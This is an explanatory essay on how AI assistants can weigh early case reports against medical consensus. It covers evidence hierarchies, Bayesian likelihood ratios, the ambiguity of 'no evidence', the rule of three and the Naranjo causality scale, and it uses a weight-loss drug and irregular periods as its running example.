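# How AI assistants should weigh case reports against consensus when knowledge is still emerging

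## Case reports, consensus and the position of an AI assistant

AI assistants are chat programs built on large language models, which learn from large collections of text. People ask them many medical questions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT, the company's assistant, about health, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Health was also the largest subject in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations. One conversation in ten was mainly about health.

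Many of these questions have settled answers, but people ask others when the evidence is still a handful of reports. Suppose a woman started a recently approved weight-loss drug two months ago, and her periods have since become irregular. She has found a dozen people online who describe the same thing, but the drug's official page doesn't list it as an effect. She asks an assistant whether the drug is the cause.

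Something similar has happened with semaglutide and tirzepatide, which are widely used for diabetes and weight loss. In *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities*, Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort 410,198 Reddit posts. Of the 67,008 users who said they took one of the drugs, 29,172 described at least one side effect. Most complaints were familiar, such as nausea. But nearly 4% of those 29,172 users described reproductive symptoms, mainly menstrual changes, which the researchers class as not previously reported with these drugs. They suggest that the drugs might cause these symptoms through their action on the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate the menstrual cycle, but note that weight loss can also disturb the cycle. They do not conclude that the drugs are the cause. An assistant that answered the woman's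 question with a flat yes or no would therefore be claiming more than anyone yet knows.

### Case report, early signal, consensus

A case report is a published or submitted description of what happened to one patient, or a few, without a comparison group. The online accounts are poor case reports because, as Sehgal and colleagues note, people who post rarely give their dose or length of treatment consistently, and nobody has examined them.

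An early signal is information suggesting a new effect or event that nobody has yet confirmed or refuted. Drug-safety specialists use a somewhat stricter definition. The one the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences adopted in 2009 requires that someone has judged the suspected link likely enough to justify checking it (reproduced in Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). A dozen forum posts that no specialist has looked at would not yet meet that standard.

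Consensus is the conclusion that most researchers competent on a question accept. It differs from what an official body states, and the woman's case shows why the difference matters: the official page is silent about menstrual changes, but there may be no consensus at all, because hardly anyone has studied the question. Official documents are also imperfect records of what researchers think. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that the product summaries European regulators approve include some reactions only as a precaution, without real evidence that the drug causes them, and that the summaries for similar drugs contradict one another. (The phrase "no evidence" has an ambiguity of its own, which the next section takes up.)

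### The ranking of evidence and what it is for

Medical students learn to rank studies by their design. Systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question, are usually at the top. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, come next, followed by observational studies, which compare people who happened to take a treatment with people who did not. Case reports are at or near the bottom.

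The ranking dates from 1979, when the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination proposed a way to grade evidence that an intervention is effective (Field 2025, *Levels of evidence*). The first version rated randomised trials as good evidence, cohort and case-control studies (the two main observational designs) as fair, and expert opinion as poor. The GRADE Working Group, in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, judged this too simple because it gave no guidance on small, badly designed trials, conflicting trials, or convincing observational results. Field mentions a database that now holds 195 variants of the ranking.

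Randomisation ranks highly because it solves a problem in measuring benefits. Doctors give more treatment to patients with a worse outlook. If treated patients do worse than untreated ones, the treatment may be useless, or the patients may have been sicker at the start. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and assigning treatment by chance removes it. Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, argues that unexpected harms mostly avoid this problem. A doctor who prescribes ampicillin to someone who has never taken a penicillin cannot foresee a rash, so the likelihood of a rash does not influence who gets the drug. Records from ordinary practice can therefore show how often rashes occur. For discovering new effects, Vandenbroucke reverses the ranking, with case reports at the top and randomised trials at the bottom.

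The argument works only when the reason for prescribing has nothing to do with the suspected harm. It doesn't fit the woman's question, because doctors prescribe weight-loss drugs to people with obesity, and Sehgal and colleagues cite evidence linking both weight gain and weight loss to irregular periods in women with obesity. A simple comparison of women on the drug with all other women would therefore mislead. Vandenbroucke acknowledges such cases and proposes asking, before trusting the result, whether researchers can list, measure and adjust for the main differences between the groups.

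Rare harms are also hard to detect because doing so takes large studies. Nayak (2010), in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication*, notes that finding an event rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes a study of more than 3,000 people. If a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, a study of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it harms 1 in 10,000, the chance drops to about 26%, and a single case among 3,000 people would hardly stand out. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, many trials also exclude groups more likely to suffer harm, and trial reports are unlikely to reveal new, rare or long-term effects. When millions of people then take the drug, the first sign of harm is often a single case described by a doctor or patient.

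The record of withdrawn drugs partly supports this. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that case reports were the best evidence available before withdrawal for 330 of the 462 products (71%). An earlier study by the same group, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, found that randomised comparisons supported only eight of 95 withdrawals over deaths. However, the share of withdrawals based on case reports fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008 (9 of 26, a small sample). Case reports have often been enough for regulators to act on, but these figures can't show how often such reports turn out to be right, because they leave out reports that didn't lead to a withdrawal.

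Newer rankings take some account of this. The Australian scheme of 1999 ranked only studies of interventions, and *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* (Merlin, Weston and Tooher, 2009) describes how it was revised to cover other kinds of clinical question. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) arranges its table by the question being asked, so the best evidence on how common a problem is comes from local surveys, not trials. Case reports still have a modest place. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series* puts them at level 4, credits them with identifying new adverse events, and warns authors not to write as though they had established a cause.

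### Bayes' rule in odds form

A ranking of study designs cannot tell the woman how likely it is that her drug is responsible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can at least organise the question. In its simplest form it uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before and after the new observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

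Suppose one in a hundred suspicions like this one proves correct, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Then someone reports an observation that is 20 times more probable if the drug causes the symptom than if it does not. The posterior odds are 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. Even after this strong evidence, the suspicion is more likely false than true, but its probability has risen substantially from 1%. A second, independent observation with a likelihood ratio of 5 would bring the odds to 100 to 99, about even.

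Whether a dozen online accounts deserve a likelihood ratio of 20 depends on the background rate, meaning how often the event occurs in similar people who were not exposed to the suspected cause. Suppose 10,000 women take the drug and use online forums, and 1% of similar women not taking it would notice newly irregular periods over two months. About a hundred of the 10,000 would then have the symptom by coincidence. Twelve of them posting about it would be unsurprising whether or not the drug does anything, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. If the dozen accounts instead described a disease that one person in a million develops each year, we would expect only about 0.01 coincidental cases a year among the same 10,000 women, and twelve genuine cases would be overwhelming evidence.

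The starting odds matter as much, and Vandenbroucke suspects that they explain part of the reputation of randomised trials. Researchers start a trial when the odds that the treatment works are roughly even. If a trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and turns even odds into 16 to 1. If the hypothesis started with one chance in 100,000, about what Vandenbroucke assigns to a single genetic variant picked from the whole genome, the same result would raise its chance to only about 1 in 6,000. Case reports often concern hypotheses with low starting odds, so many of them would turn out to be wrong even if the observation itself were good.

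### How an assistant's position differs from a doctor's

A doctor who heard the woman's question could examine her, order a pregnancy test, ask what else she takes, stop the drug and see what happens, and send a report to the regulator. An assistant works mostly from what she types, although since July 2026 ChatGPT users in the United States have also been able to connect their medical records. The assistant was probably trained on far more medical text than the doctor has read, but that text is skewed in a particular direction.

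Language models learn best what their training text repeats. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) established that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many training documents concern it, and that the relationship is causal. New findings appear in few documents because people have had little time to write about them. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the open training text of OLMo 2 for the titles of Cochrane systematic reviews and found that the average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. A recent case report will usually be mentioned even less than a recent Cochrane review. Much of the time, favouring repeated claims does no harm, since people repeat settled views partly because those views have held up. But older claims have also had more time to be repeated, and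 a model has no obvious way to distinguish a claim that survived many tests from one that has merely been around for a long time.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Developers usually publish one, but a model's knowledge of a topic can effectively stop well before that date. *Dated Data* (2024) traced part of this mismatch to the web crawls that supply most training text, because a crawl from one year contains many older copies of the same pages. Users cannot rely on asking the model for its cutoff either. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, gave its cutoff as 2021, while its developer stated August 2023 and the benchmark's measurements pointed to April and August 2023. An assistant may therefore know a recently approved drug only from its trials and lack information from the period in which rare harms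 come to light.

Retrieval partly fixes this. The assistant searches for current pages and adds their text to the question before it answers. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that retrieval reduces a model's dependence on how often a fact appeared in training. But the search results are uneven. For the woman's question, they might include the official page, a news story, two forum threads and one published case report, and the assistant has to weigh them. Even when the results include an authoritative page, the assistant may not fully apply it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the text of revised clinical guidelines. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but applied only 77.9% in full. A later section examines such measurements.

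The last difference is scale. A doctor who dismisses a complaint too quickly affects their own patients, but another doctor may take the same complaint seriously. An assistant gives similar answers to everyone who asks a similar question, so its mistakes don't average out. They can also distort the evidence. Sehgal and colleagues caution that what people believe about a drug may influence which symptoms they report. If an assistant tells thousands of users that a drug disturbs the menstrual cycle, more of them will notice irregular periods, blame the drug and post about it, and later searches will find those posts. The posts would look like independent evidence even though the assistant had prompted them.

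### The two errors

An assistant can go wrong by dismissing a true signal or by spreading a false one.

Dismissing case reports can delay action on a harmful drug. Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of six years between the first report of an adverse reaction and the first withdrawal of the product, and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Such delays have many causes, including under-reporting, and an assistant that tells patients their symptom has nothing to do with the drug gives them a reason not to report it. False alarms also do harm, because people stop a treatment that was helping them, and regulators or manufacturers may remove a useful drug from sale. Cutroneo and colleagues describe published studies that already contribute to such alarm by treating the number of reports as a measure of risk.

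With the same evidence, an assistant that makes one of these errors less often will make the other more often. If it affirmed a hundred suspicions that each had the 17% probability worked out above, it would be wrong about 83 times. If it denied them all, it would miss about 17 real harms and repeat each denial to everyone who asked. Bayes' rule does not determine which error is worse. That depends on the penalty for being wrong, which Vandenbroucke calls the loss function and which varies with the case. A woman who mentions irregular periods to her doctor because of a false signal loses very little, but a man who stops taking his heart medicine because of one may die.

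## What "no evidence" can mean

The woman with irregular periods might read on an official page that there is "no evidence" that her weight-loss drug affects the menstrual cycle. That sentence could be true in four quite different situations:

- Nobody has looked. The researchers who ran the drug's trials never asked participants about their periods, and no one has studied the question since.
- Researchers have looked, but in studies too small to tell.
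- Researchers have looked in adequate studies and found nothing.
- Evidence exists, but not of a kind the speaker accepts. The speaker may know about the online accounts, for instance, but count only controlled studies.

"No evidence" can mean that adequate studies found nothing, in which case she should suspect another cause. It can also mean that nobody has looked, in which case she has learned almost nothing about the drug.

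Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained about this in a December 2021 essay, *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is a Red Flag for Bad Science Communication*. *The Trouble With 'No Evidence'* (CAV, 2021) quotes a passage in which Alexander argues that science communicators use the phrase both for claims that are plausible but unchecked and for claims that researchers have firmly refuted. He imagines a newspaper reader who reads that there is "no evidence" of human-to-human transmission of the coronavirus (a later section examines the World Health Organization's January 2020 statement on this), none linking the virus to indoor dining, and no hard evidence that a new strain is more transmissible. Each time, the opposite turns out to be true within a month. When the reader then sees that there is "no evidence" that 45,000 people died of vaccine complications, they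 have little reason to feel reassured.

Doctors use the phrase in the same loose way. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, Braithwaite (2020) counted 3,055 appearances of "there is no evidence to suggest" in MEDLINE, an index of medical literature, and called the phrase "ambiguous while seeming precise". It can mean that nobody has tested something. For example, there is no evidence that an ambulance is better than a taxi for someone with acute bleeding in the gut, because nobody has compared the two. It can also mean that a treatment is a close call, with risks that exceed the benefits for some patients but not for others. A doctor who takes the phrase to mean "proven useless" when a treatment is only untested may withhold something that would have helped.

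### Studies too small to tell

Altman and Bland (1995, *Statistics notes*) objected to calling a trial "negative" because it showed no statistically significant difference between treatments. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A trial can miss that threshold because the treatments are equally good, or because it enrolled too few patients. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials without significant results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1978 and 1979. Only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in effectiveness between the treatments.

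One trial they criticise compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject the veins to close them. The trial had 100 patients, although the published calculation suggested that it needed 1,800. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of differences compatible with the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

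The same mistake delayed a treatment that works. Researchers pooled 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, and found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Only five of the trials had shown a significant effect on their own, so anyone who counted the other 19 as evidence against the drugs would have concluded that they didn't work.

Altman and Bland accept that doctors should usually wait for positive evidence before adopting a new treatment, but they are less comfortable applying the same rule to possible public hazards. Their 1995 examples include antimony in cot mattresses as a cause of sudden infant death and the transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy ("mad cow disease") from cows. In March 1996, the British government announced that the cattle disease had probably infected people. In 1998, an expert inquiry rejected the mattress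 theory. Readers in 1995 could not have told from the words "no evidence" which suspicion was sound.

### When finding nothing counts against a hypothesis

The title of Altman and Bland's article, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", has become a proverb. It is right if "evidence" means proof, but slightly too strong as a statement about probability. Finding nothing does count against a hypothesis if a positive finding was probable had the hypothesis been true. The likelihood ratio makes this exact:

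likelihood ratio of a null result = probability of finding nothing if the effect is real ÷ probability of finding nothing if it is not

The trial described in the previous section detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. It therefore gives a null result 20% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it isn't, so a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Someone who gave the effect a 50% chance before the trial should lower that to about 17% after a null result. The octreotide trial was much weaker. According to Altman and Bland, it had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference worth detecting existed. That equals the false positive rate, so the likelihood ratio was 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the lack of significance alone gave no information about whether the difference existed.

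The arithmetic is similar for a rare side effect. Suppose a drug causes a reaction in 1 person in 10,000, and the reaction almost never happens otherwise. As the previous section noted, a trial of 3,000 people taking the drug has only about a 26% chance of including a case, so the chance of no cases is 74% (0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times). If the drug does not cause the reaction, that chance is practically 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.74, and finding no cases in the trial shows little. A study of 100,000 people taking the drug would include ten cases on average, and only about one such study in 22,000 would include none. Finding no cases in a study that large all but rules out an effect of that size, as the table shows for someone who began at 50%.

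| People taking the drug | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none if the effect is real | Probability that the effect is real after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

These figures assume that the researchers would notice every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers behind any "zero events" claim looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the study of 100,000 relied on records that capture only one case in ten, we would expect those records to show a single case, and finding none would be no stronger evidence than finding none in a study of 10,000 that caught every case. A reaction that takes two years to develop won't appear in a one-year study of any size.

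The figures also assume that the reaction has almost no background rate. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 gets it without taking the drug. Among 100,000 people there would be about 100 cases without the drug's effect and 110 with it. Chance alone shifts such a count by ten or so in either direction, so the study would miss the effect about four times in five, even if the researchers knew the background rate exactly. Irregular periods, for example, are so common that researchers would expect to see cases even if the drug had no effect, and only a comparison with similar women who don't take the drug could show whether it adds to them.

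### The rule of three

After a study with no events, a reader may want to know how high the risk could still be. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use a shortcut that the Canadian statistician Hanley had set out in 1983. If each person's risk is p, the probability that n people all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the one that brings this probability down to 5%:

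(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small risks ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if no events occur in n people, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. The approximation is close even for 20 people, where the rule gives 15% and the exact figure is 14%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. By the rule, the risk could still be as high as 3%. No events among 3,000 people is compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the 1 in 10,000 risk in the earlier example. If there are no events among 30,000 people, the upper limit falls to 1 in 10,000, and with 100,000 people it falls to about 1 in 33,000.

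Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the surgeons reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Still, the highest risk compatible with the results ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The higher figures came from the smaller series, which held less information, and did not mean that those surgeons' patients were in more danger.

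People can mistake this upper limit for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that uses the rule of three to assign frequencies to some reactions reported only after a drug goes on sale, and notes that the results can be too high. Suppose none of 3,000 trial participants had a certain reaction, but doctors later report a few cases among millions of users. The rule gives a frequency of up to 1 in 1,000, although the true risk might be a hundred times lower. An assistant that mistook that figure for a measured rate would frighten people unnecessarily.

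### "Has not been ruled out"

However large n becomes, 3/n never reaches zero. No finite study can show that a drug never causes a given effect, which is why Altman and Bland write that "we can never prove the absence of a relation". So if ruling something out means excluding any risk at all, "has not been ruled out" is permanently true of every suspected side effect, including the imaginary ones. Since the sentence is true whether or not the effect is real, its likelihood ratio is 1. (The changed page on vaccines and autism from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which a later section discusses, leans on this wording.)

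"No evidence of harm" and "harm has not been ruled out" can describe the same data. If 3,000 people took a drug and none had a particular reaction, the manufacturer can say the first and a campaigner can say the second. Both are correct, but it is more useful to say that the risk of that reaction is probably below 1 in 1,000.

Researchers can rule out an effect above a stated size. Whether a smaller effect matters depends on how serious the harm is and how many people are exposed. If 30 million people take a drug, a risk of 1 in 33,000 would mean about 900 cases. That would justify another study if the reaction were fatal, but hardly if it were a passing rash. Saying that something has "not been ruled out" also makes sense when a test could settle the matter. A doctor who tells a woman that pregnancy has not been ruled out means that she hasn't taken a pregnancy test yet, and she can take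 one.

### Evidence the speaker does not accept

In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for one. The paper is satirical, but the search result was real, and if only randomised trials count, there is no evidence that parachutes save lives.

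Evidence other than trials overwhelmingly shows that parachutes work. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues, 2018) reports that they raise survival from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. If parachutes did nothing, the survival of thousands of jumpers would be almost impossible, so the likelihood ratio in favor of their working is enormous.

People sometimes use the parachute comparison to defend treatments with far smaller effects. Hayes and colleagues examined 822 articles that cited the parachute paper and found 35 that likened a medical practice to a parachute or used the argument to justify the practice. Few medical practices offer a benefit as large as a parachute's. When a treatment helps only modestly and some patients would have recovered anyway, a doctor would be nearly as likely to see good results if the treatment did nothing. Informal evidence deserves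 weight when it would be very surprising if the treatment had no effect. Ruling out all informal evidence in advance skips that judgment, which has to be made case by case.

*Heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests replacing "no evidence" with "no reason" and checking whether the sentence still sounds true. "There is no evidence that holding on to the tail of a departing plane is dangerous" might pass, since presumably nobody has studied it, but "there is no reason to think that holding on is dangerous" is absurd. The check works well when everyone already knows the answer. It helps less with a new drug and an unfamiliar symptom, because the reader doesn't know whether there is a reason, and someone already convinced of a false claim will find one.

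### The burden of proof

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wrote weekly analyses of the pandemic, answered Alexander's essay by restating his own "Law of No Evidence", which treats any use of the phrase as "evidence of bullshit". He thought Alexander was too kind in attributing the phrase largely to confusion about how evidence works. He believes people use it to manipulate, switching between "this is false" and "no randomised trial has proved this". He compares them to a criminal court, which excludes some facts for good reasons, but a detective may know who did it long before there is enough evidence for an arrest, and should act on that knowledge.

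The court comparison is good, but the accusation of bad faith is hard to test, and the law is too broad because people also say "no evidence" about claims that adequate studies have tested and failed to support. The phrase is a reason to ask what the speaker means, not to believe the claim. A reader who treats every such denial as a sign of a cover-up will misjudge the claim of 45,000 vaccine deaths.

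The best defence of the phrase is that it keeps the burden of proof on the person making the claim. Anyone can suggest side effects faster than researchers can test them, and most of the suggestions will be wrong. If each one stood until somebody disproved it, few drugs would stay in use. Public bodies have a further reason for caution. A commenter on *Heuristic* points out that individuals who act on a rumour take the responsibility themselves, while a health authority that did the same would be reckless on behalf of the public. Even Braithwaite, who wants doctors to drop the phrase, thinks it sensible to hold back an unproven treatment that could do harm or use a lot of resources.

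The burden of proof determines who should produce the evidence and what to do in the meantime. It doesn't make an untested claim improbable, and an official can admit that nobody has studied the question without shifting the burden. The burden also depends on the wording. Before anyone has studied a drug, it is true both that there is "no evidence that the drug is harmful" and that there is "no evidence that the drug is safe", but the first wording leaves the patient to prove harm, while the second leaves the manufacturer to prove safety.

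### The Omicron headline

In December 2021, the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was spreading quickly in Britain, where Delta had been dominant. On 17 December, the *Financial Times* ran a headline that Hot Air's *"No evidence" that Omicron is less severe than Delta, say UK researchers* (2021) reproduces. The headline was based on a report dated the day before by Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London. But Al Jazeera's *'No evidence' Omicron milder than Delta, British researchers say* quotes the report as finding no evidence of Omicron having "different severity" from Delta. "No evidence that Omicron is more severe than Delta" would have been an equally accurate headline and would have given readers nearly the opposite impression.

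The study was too small to settle the question. The researchers warned that their hospital data were very limited. CIDRAP's *Uncertainty swirls around Omicron COVID-19 severity* reported that Britain had confirmed only 14,909 Omicron cases, including 3,201 added that day, which may help explain why. The headline also left out early anecdotal evidence of milder illness from South Africa, though scientists thought it was too soon for firm conclusions.

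Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, took the report as modestly bad news. Alexander's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* records that their consensus probability that Omicron was less lethal than Delta fell from 72% to 63% when the study came out, then recovered and reached 80%. A reader who took "no evidence" to mean "false" would have dropped to nearly zero. In odds, the forecasters went from about 2.6 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. If the study alone caused that fall, they gave the null result a likelihood ratio of about 0.66, close to the 0.74 for a trial of 3,000 people in which nobody has a 1-in-10,000 reaction. That seems about right for a study with so little hospital data, whichever way the question was later resolved.

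On 22 December, Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2021) published a larger analysis, covering every PCR-confirmed case in England with a specimen taken between 1 and 14 December. This time Ferguson reported "evidence of a moderate reduction" in the risk of hospitalisation, in Imperial College London's *Some reduction in hospitalisation for Omicron v Delta in England*. Part of the reduction was due to patients' existing immunity rather than the virus itself. Over half of the English population may already have had COVID-19 before Omicron arrived, and immunity from those infections was keeping many people out of hospital.

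## What a single case report can show

The weight of a case report depends first on how many similar cases the background rate would produce by coincidence.

### Expected coincidences

Suppose 10 million people receive a new vaccine. A certain nerve disorder strikes 1 person in 100,000 each year, and doctors report every case that begins within 14 days of the injection. The number of cases to expect by chance is

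10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 14/365 ≈ 3.8

About four people would develop the disorder in those two weeks even if everyone had been injected with salt water instead of the vaccine. A doctor who sees one of the four may well be alarmed, because the patient was healthy until the injection. But a single published report of such a case would not be evidence against the vaccine.

Five cases would add almost no evidence. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so when 3.8 cases are expected, chance alone produces five or more about one time in three. Forty cases would be very hard to attribute to chance, which would produce that many less than once in a trillion trillion times.

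What five cases show also depends on the size of the suspected effect. If the vaccine doubled the risk for two weeks, we would expect 7.7 cases, and exactly five would be somewhat less likely than if the vaccine had no effect (a likelihood ratio of 0.69). If it raised the risk by 20%, exactly five would be very slightly more likely than with no effect (1.16). So five cases are weak evidence against a doubling and almost no evidence for or against a small increase.

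All this assumes that doctors report every case. If they report only one in ten, we should expect 0.38 coincidental reports, and five would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 times. The expected number also depends on the time window. Someone who hears of a case on day 20 and then decides to count three weeks has raised it from 3.8 to 5.8, and needs to disclose that they chose the window after hearing of the case.

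### What makes a report stronger

Like a low background rate, other features of a case strengthen the report to the extent that they would be surprising if the drug were unrelated to the illness.

Timing is the most obvious evidence that a drug caused an illness. A coincidental illness is equally likely to begin on any day of the year, so it has a 3.8% chance of beginning in the fortnight after a patient takes the drug. If nine in ten of the illnesses the drug causes begin in that fortnight, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.038, or about 23. However, that figure holds only if we would have heard of the case whatever its timing. Patients and doctors often suspect a drug because the illness came soon after it, so nearly all the cases they report will have close timing, including the coincidental ones. And anyone who has restricted the count to a 14-day window, as in the vaccine example, can't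 count the timing again.

Recovery after the patient stops the drug is informative only if the illness would otherwise have continued. Suppose 90% of headaches caused by a drug clear within a week of stopping it, but 60% of other headaches also clear within a week. Recovery then has a likelihood ratio of just 1.5. The ratio would be far higher for a rash that had lasted a year. If the patient doesn't recover, the drug may still be the cause, because some damage is permanent.

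The evidence is stronger if the illness returns when the patient restarts the drug, which specialists call a positive rechallenge. For the woman with irregular periods, even this would be modest evidence. If her periods had a 30% chance of becoming irregular again anyway, and a 90% chance if the drug was responsible, one return would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Collapse within minutes of every injection would be much harder to explain by chance. Patients who expect a symptom may also notice or produce it, so a rechallenge is stronger evidence when the patient doesn't know which doses contain the drug. Doctors cannot ethically repeat a reaction that might kill, so this evidence is often missing for the worst harms.

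A dose response, in which the illness worsens at higher doses and eases at lower ones, is also hard to explain by coincidence, provided the doctor didn't change the dose because of the illness. Finally, a laboratory test may find something that is rare unless a drug caused the illness. If 90% of patients with a drug-induced illness have a certain antibody, but only 1 in 1,000 patients with the ordinary form do, finding the antibody has a likelihood ratio of 900.

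Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, examined how well such features predict which reports prove correct. Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, collected first reports of suspected reactions from the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals and checked what had become of them 18 years later. Of 47 anecdotal reports, 28 were already convincing when they appeared. Some described an immediate collapse, or damage where the drug was applied. In five, the reaction had returned when the drug was given again. Another report described five patients who had all taken degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic rarely used in that state, and developed the same rare kidney disorder.

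The other 19 reports needed confirmation, and only seven received it. Venning counted those seven as clearly correct, along with the 28 judged convincing from the features themselves, for a total of 35 out of 47. That total deserves some caution because it can't also test the features used to reach it. The 19 weaker reports are a better test because Venning judged them by later evidence.

Venning also labelled each reaction as an extension of the drug's normal action or an aberrant effect unrelated to it. Among the 19, later evidence confirmed four of the five that extended the drug's normal action, but only three of the 14 aberrant ones. The numbers are tiny, and Venning assigned the labels with hindsight, but they are some evidence that known pharmacology should raise the prior odds. A mechanism that is merely plausible should raise them less. The antibiotic nitrofurantoin is chemically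 related to a drug known to cause a certain anaemia, yet after one report in 1963, nobody published another case for 18 years.

### The Naranjo score

Doctors who judge such cases by instinct often disagree. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) breaks the judgment into ten scored questions. The table shortens the questions and uses the points listed in LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-induced liver injury. An answer of "don't know" always scores 0.

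| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Could another cause explain it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
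| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it change in severity with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The woman with irregular periods scores 2 because they began after she started the drug, and loses 1 because weight loss could explain them. The remaining questions add nothing, so her total is 1, or "possible". Almost any complaint that begins after someone takes a drug would score the same. An assistant that reported the label without explaining this would make a very weak suspicion sound like a finding.

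The scale made raters more consistent. When two doctors and four pharmacists judged published cases using only the definitions of the four categories, pairs of them agreed on 41% to 57% of cases. With the questionnaire, they agreed on 83% to 92%. But Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that raters can agree and all be wrong. They had no independent record of which reactions were real, so they compared the raters with a panel of three experts, all of whom had helped develop the scale.

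The weights are also a problem. Adding points makes sense if each point stands for a fixed multiplication of the odds, but Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, note that nobody justified the weights or the cut-offs. An event that merely follows the drug gets as many points as one that returns on rechallenge, although nearly every suspected reaction follows the drug. No question covers the event's background rate, so a common headache and a one-in-a-million nerve disorder can receive the same score.

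Missing information also lowers the score on the Naranjo scale. Gallagher and colleagues found that patients with repeated fevers and low white-cell counts during chemotherapy, whom every assessor considered definite cases, did not reach the 9 points the scale requires for "definite". They designed a flowchart to replace it. When seven assessors rated the same 40 cases with both tools, they chose "definite" in 8 of 280 ratings with the Naranjo scale and 125 of 280 with the flowchart. The label therefore depends heavily on the tool used. This result doesn't show that the flowchart is right, because its designers had revised it until they were satisfied with its answers.

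The scale performs even worse for some organs. LiverTox cites a study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed on only 45% of cases, compared with 72% using a method designed for the liver. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* mentions a 2008 review that found 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused a reaction, but no agreement on which is best.

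### When one case is enough

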